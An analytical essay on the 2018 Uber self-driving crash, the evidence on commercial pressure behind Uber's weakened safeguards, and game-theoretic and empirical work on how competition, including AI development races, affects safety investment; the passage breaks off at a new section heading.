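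This is a fair reason to doubt that every attentive driver would have stopped, but it doesn't show that attention was irrelevant. With two to three seconds available, some drivers would probably have stopped and others would have hit Herzberg at a lower speed. The NTSB claimed only that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Templeton's view that the driver and Uber shared the blame fits the evidence better than blaming only one of them. He thinks the Uber employees who blamed the driver were partly right, because her job was to catch the prototype's mistakes. But Uber's managers and procedures had put her in the car alone. The 18 earlier phone violations strengthen his point about Uber, because they made another violation foreseeable.

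### The evidence of pressure

The NTSB explained how Uber's safeguards failed but said little about why the company accepted such weak ones. Evidence about its reasons comes from Uber's public admissions, internal documents that journalists saw, and current and former employees, most of them anonymous.

Uber's own statements are the firmest evidence. It told the NTSB that using one person per car let it run more cars. In a safety report published in November 2018, it also acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". As Business Insider explains, the whole industry had judged cars by how many miles they drove without human help. Each takeover by a safety driver made that number worse, so employees might feel pressure not to intervene when they should. Uber had little reason to invent this admission. It has only a loose connection to the crash, however,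 because the Tempe driver failed to take over because she was not watching, not because she hesitated.

The best-known figures come from Daisuke Wakabayashi's New York Times article *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, based on 100 pages of company documents and two unnamed people familiar with the Arizona operation. He reported that in March 2018 Uber was struggling to meet its target of 13 miles between human takeovers. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, had averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California the year before. Some retellings, including one by Boing Boing (2018), wrongly gave the target as Uber's actual average.

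The two numbers may not measure the same thing. Lee (2018) first treated them as comparable, then rewrote his article after a reader objected. Waymo's figure covered only takeovers for safety reasons, whereas Uber's may have covered all takeovers. Uber told the Times that the rate depends on the roads, the type of test and the software settings. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* reports that Uber had encouraged one group of its Arizona drivers to take over for small things, such as a sharp turn.

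Uber's earlier figures show how much the average distance between interventions depends on which ones are counted. In one week of March 2017, on a loop at Arizona State University, its cars averaged 1.3 miles between human interventions of any kind. They averaged 7 miles between "bad experiences", Uber's term for hard braking, jerks and other behaviour that might startle a passenger. They drove all 449 miles that week without a "critical" intervention, in which the system gives up control or the driver prevents a likely collision. Anand also describes Waymo's 2016 report to California, which counted 124 takeovers in about 636,000 miles, or one every 5,100 miles, but left out "many thousands" of routine ones. If there were 5,000 of those, including them would have reduced the average to about 125 miles.

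Uber was probably still a long way behind its rivals, though the documents don't show that its cars were 400 times worse than Waymo's. Lee points out that Waymo was already running some cars without a safety driver. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, reported about 1,250 miles between safety-related takeovers in California. It tested on the crowded streets of San Francisco, whereas the Phoenix area's wide suburban roads are among the easiest in the country. Uber had improved from the 0.8 miles per intervention that Morris (2017) reported a year earlier, but its cars still had trouble with construction zones and tall vehicles.

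Business Insider's investigation connects this weakness to specific decisions. The unit was preparing a ride for Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, around April 2018 and a large public demonstration at the end of the year. Retellings sometimes merge the two events, but the November 2017 document that allowed one "bad experience" per ride concerned the public demonstration. Uber was already counting bad experiences in March 2017, when Travis Kalanick ran the company, so it did not invent the measure to please Khosrowshahi.

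The engineers sent their email turning off emergency manoeuvres on safety grounds two days after that document. Only the timing and insiders' interpretations link the email to the demonstration. One insider observed that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Business Insider says only that a wish to please the boss may have been part of the motive. A few weeks later, the engineers restored some of the car's ability to swerve but not its ability to brake hard. Swerving also disturbs passengers, so this change fits an attempt to judge each manoeuvre's risks at least as well as it fits a general push for comfort.

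The claim about milestone bonuses is weaker. One former engineer blamed them for all the unit's bad behaviour, but nobody in the article links a bonus to the removal of a particular safeguard.

Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* transcribes a staff meeting at which Uber's leaders rejected the article's overall picture. Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, accused the journalists of asking former employees for "sensational bits". Business Insider replied that all its sources had worked at Uber on the day of the crash. Khosrowshahi said the article was not a true reflection of the unit, but also that "we have screwed up". Neither man disputed the two November messages, which makes it more likely that the article reported them accurately but does not settle what motivated the messages.

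Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, sent a written warning to the unit's head, other executives and company lawyers (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). Miller wrote that some safety drivers seemed poorly vetted or trained, that repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal, and that the unit needed a culture "rooted in safety". He also said that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He added that the cars should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles" (Sherman, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*).

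Miller's email is good evidence of what executives had heard, because he signed it and sent it before anyone knew about the crash. His damage figures are harder to interpret. They imply about 14 incidents in February alone, but Uber recorded only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Miller may have included damage that occurred while people were driving. The published passages of the email are about training, discipline and culture, and do not mention rivals or deadlines.

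Business Insider describes what seems to be a separate email, which a lead safety driver sent to Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash. It listed grievances about mismanagement and working conditions. According to the article, drivers' biggest complaint at the time was having to work alone.

### Whether competition caused the crash

There is a strong case that competition was not why Uber disabled automatic emergency braking. Four months before the crash, when they had no accident to explain away, its engineers gave a safety reason for suppressing emergency manoeuvres. Insiders and outside commentators have nonetheless suggested a commercial motive for that decision. Uber's radars did interfere with Volvo's, and no evidence has emerged of a commercial motive for switching off Volvo's system.

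Office politics may also have influenced the planned demonstrations. According to Business Insider, directors in the unit earned around $1 million a year and feared losing their jobs and reputations if Khosrowshahi closed it. The pressure may not have come from Khosrowshahi himself, since the publication's sources said he had paid little attention to the unit in his first year because of problems in Uber's main business.

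Other failures can be explained without commercial pressure. Reviewing more videos or doing the required drug tests would have cost little and hardly delayed the programme. An engineer who worked closely with Meyhofer blamed poor communication, saying that one team would not know that another had disabled a feature. A company that had never run a safety-critical operation might have made the same mistakes even without rivals.

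The NTSB never names competition, the demonstrations or the bonuses as causes. This is weaker evidence against their influence than it may seem, because the board concentrated on which safeguards had failed and how to restore them, and did not examine executives' motives in any detail. It recorded that Uber wanted to run more cars, but did not ask why the company wanted them so soon.

The unit's leaders feared closure largely because the unit was behind its rivals. Two people familiar with Khosrowshahi's thinking told the New York Times that he had considered shutting the unit down before deciding it was important to Uber's long-term prospects. The Arizona team saw his visit as a critical chance to show progress. Wakabayashi told Cheddar that Uber was years behind Waymo and "racing to catch up".

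Uber also planned to seek approval by December 2018 for a self-driving service in Arizona, and in November 2017 it ordered 24,000 Volvos for delivery from 2019. Its software still needed frequent help, so it had to do a lot of testing quickly to meet those dates. With one person per car instead of two, the same staff could run twice as many cars.

The pressure to move fast began before the demonstrations. In autumn 2016, Anthony Levandowski, who then led the unit, told engineers to prepare cars to drive in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel by January 2017. Engineers objected that the goal was too aggressive, and Uber instead launched a trial with two people in each car. Fortune (2017) reported that at least 19 employees had left the unit in the seven months to March 2017, and that staff concerns included doubts about the ethics of deploying insufficiently tested systems. The San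 Francisco episode shows that engineers could sometimes resist a deadline. It also makes a new chief executive's visit a less likely explanation for Uber's later willingness to drop the second person.

The Business Insider article says that cutting to one person per car let Uber log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers. It does not say that Uber made the cut because of the demonstration, although Templeton says it confirms this. Uber made the cut before the product team sent its November document, so that document's "bad experience" target cannot have prompted it. Fear of closure could have prompted the cut, because Khosrowshahi had already become chief executive in August.

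Jalopnik describes two people per car as the general industry standard at the time. If that is right, Uber's competitors kept a safeguard that Uber gave up, and competition alone does not explain the difference. Uber's position far behind its rivals might explain it, and so might poor management.

Competition therefore probably contributed to the crash, mainly by making Uber want more test miles quickly. This is an inference from Uber's schedule, its position relative to competitors and its stated wish to run more cars. No public document shows a manager removing the second person from the car to catch Waymo. The more popular claim, that Uber limited its cars' automatic braking to beat competitors, has less support. With better supervision, Uber might have caught the driver's phone use even after deciding to send her out alone.

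### How Uber reorganised its testing

After the crash, Uber commissioned an external review and conducted its own. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed most of the practices the NTSB later criticised.

| Area | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two, with the passenger handling the tablet |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of recordings | A camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds |
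| Time at the wheel | At most 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | At most 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Drug tests | Irregular | Regular tests before hiring and at random |
| Phone policy | Part of a general booklet | A separate document that each driver acknowledges |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | A separate department under an experienced safety manager |

Uber moved its training and operational safety teams into the new department, so they no longer answered to the people developing and testing the cars. It also allowed any employee to report a concern and ask for testing to stop. Before these changes, Miller had to email the executives responsible for the programme he was criticising.

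The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but it said only that they began to address the problems. Uber was still building a safety management system, a formal process for identifying risks and checking that safeguards work, and expected to take four to five years to finish it. Employees told Business Insider in November 2018 that most of the same leaders remained in charge and that the culture had not really changed. According to documents the publication saw, Meyhofer's senior team was told at a meeting that September, "We need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019."

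## Models of how competition lowers safety

A company can spend too little on safety even when it has no competitors, because it does not pay for all the harm it causes. Competition lowers safety further if caution takes time, second place is worth much less than first, and customers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one. When those conditions do not hold, the effect weakens, and in some models rivals make each other more careful.

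### One firm without rivals

A firm that cares only about profit adds precautions until another dollar spent on safety saves only a dollar of its own losses. Suppose spending x million dollars on precautions leaves an expected harm of 36/(1 + x) million dollars. A firm that had to pay for all that harm would minimise x + 36/(1 + x) by spending $5 million, leaving an expected harm of $6 million.

If the firm bears only a quarter of the harm, it minimises x + 9/(1 + x) instead. It spends $2 million on precautions and leaves an expected harm of $12 million. Another dollar of precautions would prevent about four dollars of harm but save the firm only about one. Precautions and expected harm together cost society $14 million instead of $11 million.

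Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the incentives companies have to avoid causing harm. Customers may stop buying, victims may sue, and regulators may impose fines or stricter rules. They think these incentives are weaker in the AI industry than in most others, partly because customers know little about how safe an AI system is. Bystanders have even less influence, because they aren't customers and so can't stop buying the product.

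### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which isolates the effect of rivalry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

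A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In this model, the only drawback of safety is that it slows a team down, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety. Any safety the teams give up is therefore due to the race.

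Now suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth almost s − Δ to the rival, since that is the chance that its own AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival is indifferent when the two are equal:

s − Δ = s(1 − e)

s = Δ/e

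The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is greater than 1. The rival would gain by overtaking if the leader chose a higher level, and the leader could be more careful and still win if it chose a lower one.

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, it chooses s = 0.5. The rival would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to draw level, which would give it a 30 percent chance of success. Conceding is worth the same to the rival, because the leader succeeds half the time and the rival values that success at 0.6 (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

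These percentages are not forecasts, because the model uses an arbitrary scale on which adding one unit of safety removes exactly one unit of capability. The useful result is that a leader can be careful only to the extent that its lead protects it, and that a given lead protects it less when enmity is higher, meaning that its rival dreads losing more.

### More teams and more information

When more than two teams compete, the leader's advantage is its lead over the second-best team. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in skill matter much more than cutting corners. The average gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as more teams join, leaving the leader less room for caution.

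What the teams know also matters. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so the cut gains it εse/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two balance at:

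s = µ/(en)

Again, safety cannot exceed 1. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when e = 1 and µ = 3.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities at all | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 30% | 54% |

In every row, the risk is higher with five teams than with two, and it also rises with each step towards more information. A team that knows nothing cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, so the winner takes large risks only if every team is weak. But when all capabilities are public, two strong teams with similar capabilities will both cut corners.

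Neither pattern always holds. If µ is 10 and teams know only their own capabilities, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to win safely. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when information is public, compared with 78 percent when it is private. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as public or private information, but real developers could hardly choose it.

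### Companies that would all prefer more safety

Askell and colleagues treat the race to the bottom as a collective action problem. These invented figures show what one company earns, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 1 |
| Company rushes | 8 | 3 |

The company earns 2 more by rushing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both rush and earn 3 each when they could have earned 6.

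Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: each company expects the others to be careful.
- Shared upside: all gain a lot if all are careful.
- Low exposure: a company that is careful alone loses little.
- Low advantage: a company that rushes alone gains little.
- Shared downside: all lose a lot if all rush.

Trust alone would not make a company careful under the payoffs in the table, because rushing earns more even against a rival that is certain to be careful. The other factors determine how much trust is needed. Suppose the reward for rushing alone fell from 8 to 5. Being careful would then be the better choice if the company thought its rival more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. If a company that was careful alone also earned 2 instead of 1, the probability would only need to be above one-half. If, in addition, each company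 earned only 2 when both rushed, any probability above zero would be enough.

This analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues do not claim that it always does, and they present their account as a pessimistic scenario rather than a prediction.

### How much the contest adds to external costs

External costs and rivalry usually occur together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates them in a model of three frontier developers progressing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. When the developers race, this takes 18 months and carries an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, it would take 69 months, with about a 4 percent chance of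 catastrophe.

Racing is riskier than following the common rule for two reasons. Each developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and each hopes to win a larger share of the market by arriving early. Removing the contest for the market first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk. Removing it after developers already count the danger to others closes less, because the contest does more harm when they ignore that danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75.

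The model's weak point is that no data measure the strength of the contest. Gan instead set it at whatever level would make developers put half of their computing power into research. Impatience and external costs explain only a small part of that assumed speed, so the model attributes the rest to the contest. If developers race for reasons outside the model, such as national rivalry or overconfidence, the model overstates the effect of the commercial prize.

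In the model, one developer's restraint achieves little. If only one developer slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only some of the reduction in risk that the rule would bring.

### Short races and long ones

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) lets developers choose again in every round. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others instead of calculating the best move. A safe developer pays a cost and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances at a higher speed v, but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

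When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way, and two thresholds describe the outcome. Let p be the chance of a setback for a developer that is always unsafe. Two unsafe developers reach the prize v times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. They do better than the safe pair if v(1 − p) is greater than 1. Safety is therefore better for both when:

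p > 1 − 1/v

For safety to spread, a higher threshold applies. Imagine a developer that is equally likely to meet a safe rival or an unsafe one. If it is safe, it shares the prize with a safe rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it shares the prize with an unsafe rival and takes all of it from a safe one, v times as fast. Adding up the two encounters, safety earns half a prize and risk-taking earns one and a half prizes, multiplied by v(1 − p). Safety then pays better only when:

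p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, the danger is great enough that developers act safely without regulation. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe behaviour spreads even though developers would all earn more if they all acted safely. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues find that unsafe development both spreads and pays best overall, so regulation would reduce welfare.

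That last conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. The model averages the developers' earnings, and even the version with shared setbacks spreads them only among the developers. Neither version includes harm to outsiders, such as pedestrians. If outsiders' losses counted, safety would be the better outcome at risks well below 33 percent.

The length of the race affects safety because it changes what a developer has to lose. In the paper's main example, the final prize is worth 10,000 and each round is worth 4. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 per round, and unsafe developers take over even when the risk of a setback is 60 percent. If it takes a million rounds, the prize averages 0.01 per round. Safe strategies then prevail, because the income from each round matters more and a setback would destroy it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe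 Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, have since tested a version of this race on people.

### Races between states

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score wins for certain. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it to a race between two states. They call the new quantity decisiveness, m. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability:

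1/(1 + e^(−md))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time when m = 6 and more than 99 percent of the time when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Armstrong's Δ/e, where e is enmity.

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because giving up a little safety is then more likely to decide who wins. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. At lower values, knowing the gap mostly reduces the danger, since states that are far apart in capability compete less. Armstrong's warning about information therefore applies to races in which a small lead is nearly certain to win.

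Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states run dangerous tests during the race, each one's caution protects both, so each has a reason to leave the caution to the other. If the two contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its capability, each chooses only 55 percent of the safety it would otherwise have chosen. This result assumes that neither would have been completely safe to begin with. This version is closer to the Uber case than Armstrong's original model, in which only the winner's low safety can cause harm, because Uber was behind Waymo and had won nothing when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg.

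Armstrong's model also implies that close races are the most dangerous, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that the opposite can be true. In its model, two states gradually learn how a technology works, and a disaster harms both. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

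A state that is behind has only crude technology, and deploying it at once is risky. The state takes that gamble only if it is hostile enough and its technology has a real chance of winning. Otherwise it waits. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it would take less risk. A tie is therefore safer than a race with a frustrated state close behind. In Armstrong's model, the follower never gambles like this, because the highest score always wins and the leader adjusts its own safety to stay just ahead.

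Uber resembled the frustrated follower. It was well behind, it had much to lose, and its cars worked well enough to drive on public roads. The comparison is only suggestive, because Stafford and colleagues modelled states seeking a decisive military or political advantage.

In the model, making a technology safer can also make disaster more likely. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and if they draw level they use the weaker version. Research that lowered the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would start taking a risk they had previously refused. Further improvements would then reduce the overall risk, because the states would already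 be deploying.

### Whether safety slows a developer down

All these race models assume that caution costs speed. How much it costs can vary, and a small change to Armstrong's model shows the effect. Let each unit of safety reduce a team's score by k instead of 1. The rival must then cut its safety by Δ/k to overtake, and the leader chooses:

s = Δ/(ke)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, halving the speed lost per unit of safety doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. If safety doesn't slow teams down at all, every team is completely safe.

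A race model can explain why a company in Uber's position would remove the second person from each car, but it cannot easily explain why Uber neglected quick checks such as reviewing recordings of its drivers. External costs or poor management are more plausible causes of that neglect.

Carelessness can also slow a developer down. The crash halted Uber's self-driving tests on public roads for nine months. But a developer that thought an accident unlikely, or looked only at the next few months, might ignore the risk of such a delay.

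### Whether buyers can see safety

Competition can raise safety if buyers can judge it. Of all the changes to the assumptions, this one reverses the usual result most directly. Customers who recognise a safer product will pay more for it or switch to it, so a firm that neglects safety loses sales to its rivals. In the modified model, this reward offsets some of the speed a firm loses by being careful, and k falls. If the reward outweighs the lost speed, being careful puts a firm ahead. Competition then makes a firm spend more on safety when it would have spent too little as a monopolist.

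Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of AI can judge its safety well enough. A passenger cannot inspect aviation software, and neural networks are even harder to evaluate because even experts struggle to explain the networks' decisions. Buyers can learn from accidents, but rare failures take a long time to show up in a company's record.

Passengers in a self-driving car feel every needless stop, but they don't notice a one-in-a-thousand chance that the software will miss a pedestrian. Competition for passengers would therefore reward a company for raising its braking threshold, which makes the car brake less readily. People outside the car would bear most of the added risk, and they don't choose between the companies as passengers do.

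### Whether the winner takes all

Enmity in Armstrong's model can represent dislike, but between companies it mostly measures how much worse it is to come second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this explicitly with two states. Each gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W replaces enmity (e) in Armstrong's formula, a leader with a lead of 0.2 is completely safe whenever W is 0.2 or less. The race to the bottom therefore ends when the winner's advantage is modest and the leader is far enough ahead.

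Companies that enter a market later can copy the pioneer's research, learn what customers want and wait for regulations to settle. Askell and colleagues cite studies arguing that these benefits often outweigh the advantages of being first. They also point out that AI development may have no end point. Companies would then compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Speed would still be rewarded when they are close together, but a company that fell behind would have more chance to recover.

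The market for the most capable AI models may be closer to winner-takes-all than most product markets. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that these models are expensive to train but cheap to run, so a company's average cost falls as it gains customers. Early leaders also get first access to scarce data, chips and talent. The paper concludes that the market for the best models tends towards monopoly, while the market for weaker ones is highly competitive.

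The prospect of a monopoly raises the value of winning, which makes the race worse for safety. But once one company has won, it may take more account of accidents and misuse, because no competitor is forcing it to hurry. It would still ignore external costs, and a fault in a single dominant model could affect much of the economy at once.

### Whether a disaster hits everyone

In Armstrong's model, a disaster costs every team everything. A crash by a self-driving car is different, since most of the harm falls on the victim and some on the company responsible. The same indifference calculation gives the leader's safety under other assumptions, which Armstrong and colleagues did not examine. If a disaster leaves the rival unharmed and costs the winner a share h of its prize, the leader chooses:

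s = Δ + 1 − e/h

The result cannot exceed 1, and it cannot fall below Δ because the rival cannot reduce its own safety below zero. This table uses a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4.

| Who loses from a disaster | Leader's safety |
|---|---|
| Every team loses everything | 0.5 |
| Only the winner, which loses its whole prize | 0.8 |
| Mainly outsiders, while the winner loses half its prize | 0.4 |
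| Mainly outsiders, while the winner loses 40 percent of its prize or less | 0.2 |

The leader is most careful when a disaster would ruin only the leader. The rival then has less reason to overtake, because the leader's failure would not harm it. When a disaster would hit every team, the rival has an extra motive to finish first, since it would suffer from the leader's mistakes anyway. Safety is lowest when outsiders bear most of the harm. The winner then keeps most of its prize even if something goes wrong, so the race and the harm to outsiders reinforce each other.

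A shared disaster can have the opposite effect if companies can watch and respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady pace. Getting ahead of the safety research creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by about 30 percent and lowers its rival's by about 20 percent, and safety research advances at half that speed.

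If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, each gains half the difference between 30 and 20 percent, or about 5 percent a year in extra growth. They race if the annual risk of disaster from racing is lower than that. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up half of 30 percent, or about 15 percent a year. When the risk is above 15 percent, the leader does better by slowing down even if its rival doesn't, so a permanent race is no longer stable. Between 5 and 15 percent, either racing or the safe pace can last, and although both firms would be better off at the safe pace, neither can bring it about alone.

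In that middle range, firms hold back only if each would soon discover that the other was cheating. The longer a firm can hide a new AI model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. Armstrong found that information is dangerous in a model where teams learn who is ahead and then choose once. In this model, firms see what their rival is doing and can respond, so openness makes a promise to slow down easier to believe.

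*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, reaches a less hopeful result in a model where stopping is permanent. Each firm may prefer to stop only if its rival does. If the firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, or doubt that the other would ever stop, both may continue until a disaster occurs. Even when they observe each other perfectly, they never stop at a lower level of technology than a monopolist would.

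In both papers, firms hold back to protect their own profits. A disaster that ended the industry would give them a strong reason to slow down, but the death of one pedestrian threatens other companies' profits far less.

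## Evidence from experiments and from other industries

The clearest evidence that competition lowers standards comes from markets where customers benefit from lax standards and other people bear the harm, such as vehicle emissions testing. Experiments with volunteers show a weaker and less consistent effect. In some markets, including hospital care, competition has improved quality.

### A race game for two players

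Fernández Domingos and Han tested the theory of AI races by having 338 people play a simple race game online. They played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

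The player who had gone further won £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned a few pence each round, with Unsafe paying more than Safe whatever the rival did. But a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

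The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected fewer Unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the share of Unsafe choices was about 56 percent in both groups. They also expected people's general willingness to gamble to predict their choices, but it did not.

The payoffs may explain the first result. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player could win a nine-round race with one Unsafe move. Even in the 90 percent group, that move carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and it raised expected earnings from £1.18 to about £1.99. The maximum risk mattered much more for people who chose Unsafe nearly every time.

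The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. However, 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two groups. In an analysis that accounted for nationality and the pairing of players, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference.)

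The strongest result came from unplanned analyses. If a rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high (a coefficient of 0.64), enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. In the preregistered model, which adjusts for some pairs playing more riskily than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed significance. But the players were strangers matched at random, so paired players may have played alike because they were reacting to each other. If so, the lower figure understates the effect.

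The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, which is a stronger claim than its estimates support. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version that left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

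Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increases risk-taking. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game leaves out harm to other people, which matters most in a case like Elaine Herzberg's. Companies have far more than £2 at stake, months to decide, and engineers and lawyers who can object. The game does suggest that people often respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, which is an assumption in some models of repeated races.

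### Forty-five experiments on competition

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) compared people with and without competition. They had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the experiments. About half the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured donations to charity or generosity to other participants.

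On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.09 standard deviations, so a random person who faced competition would behave worse than a random person who did not about 52 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly showed no clear effect.

The effect also varied widely between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects followed a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The result of any single game, including the AI race, may therefore depend heavily on its design.

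### Inspectors who compete for customers

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests carried out by 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state licenses private garages to do the tests and fixes the price, so stations cannot attract drivers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and a station that lost them could also lose thousands of dollars of repair work.

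Each additional rival within 0.2 miles (about 320 metres) raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, that increase means about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect.

Stations do not choose their locations at random, and drivers in crowded areas might have cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at stations that had no customers to lose because they tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or an electricity company. These stations' pass rates did not rise when other stations were nearby.

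The researchers also compared older cars, which were easier to cheat on, with newer ones. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several self-checks, which the car completes only after many miles of driving. Models from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two self-checks incomplete, while later models were allowed only one. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older models by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Differences in car maintenance would not easily produce that pattern.

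Stations that had opened within the past year responded to competition much more strongly than established ones. They had few loyal customers and could not offer lower prices, and 40 percent of them closed within a year. This fits the theory that companies in a weak position take more risks, although new stations without nearby rivals were stricter than established ones.

Sweden designed its inspection market to avoid these incentives. Stations cannot sell repairs, and they can compete on price. Yet Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, found that stations with more competition passed more cars. Their data cover 22.5 million roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015, after the government ended a monopoly. One more rival raised the pass rate, which was around 71 percent, by about 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points.

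Some of the increase in the pass rate may not have made the roads less safe. If stations profit from re-inspecting cars that fail, a station without rivals has a reason to fail sound cars. Competition could then reduce needless failures as well as let faulty cars through, and the pass rate alone does not show how much of the increase came from each.

### When competition improves quality

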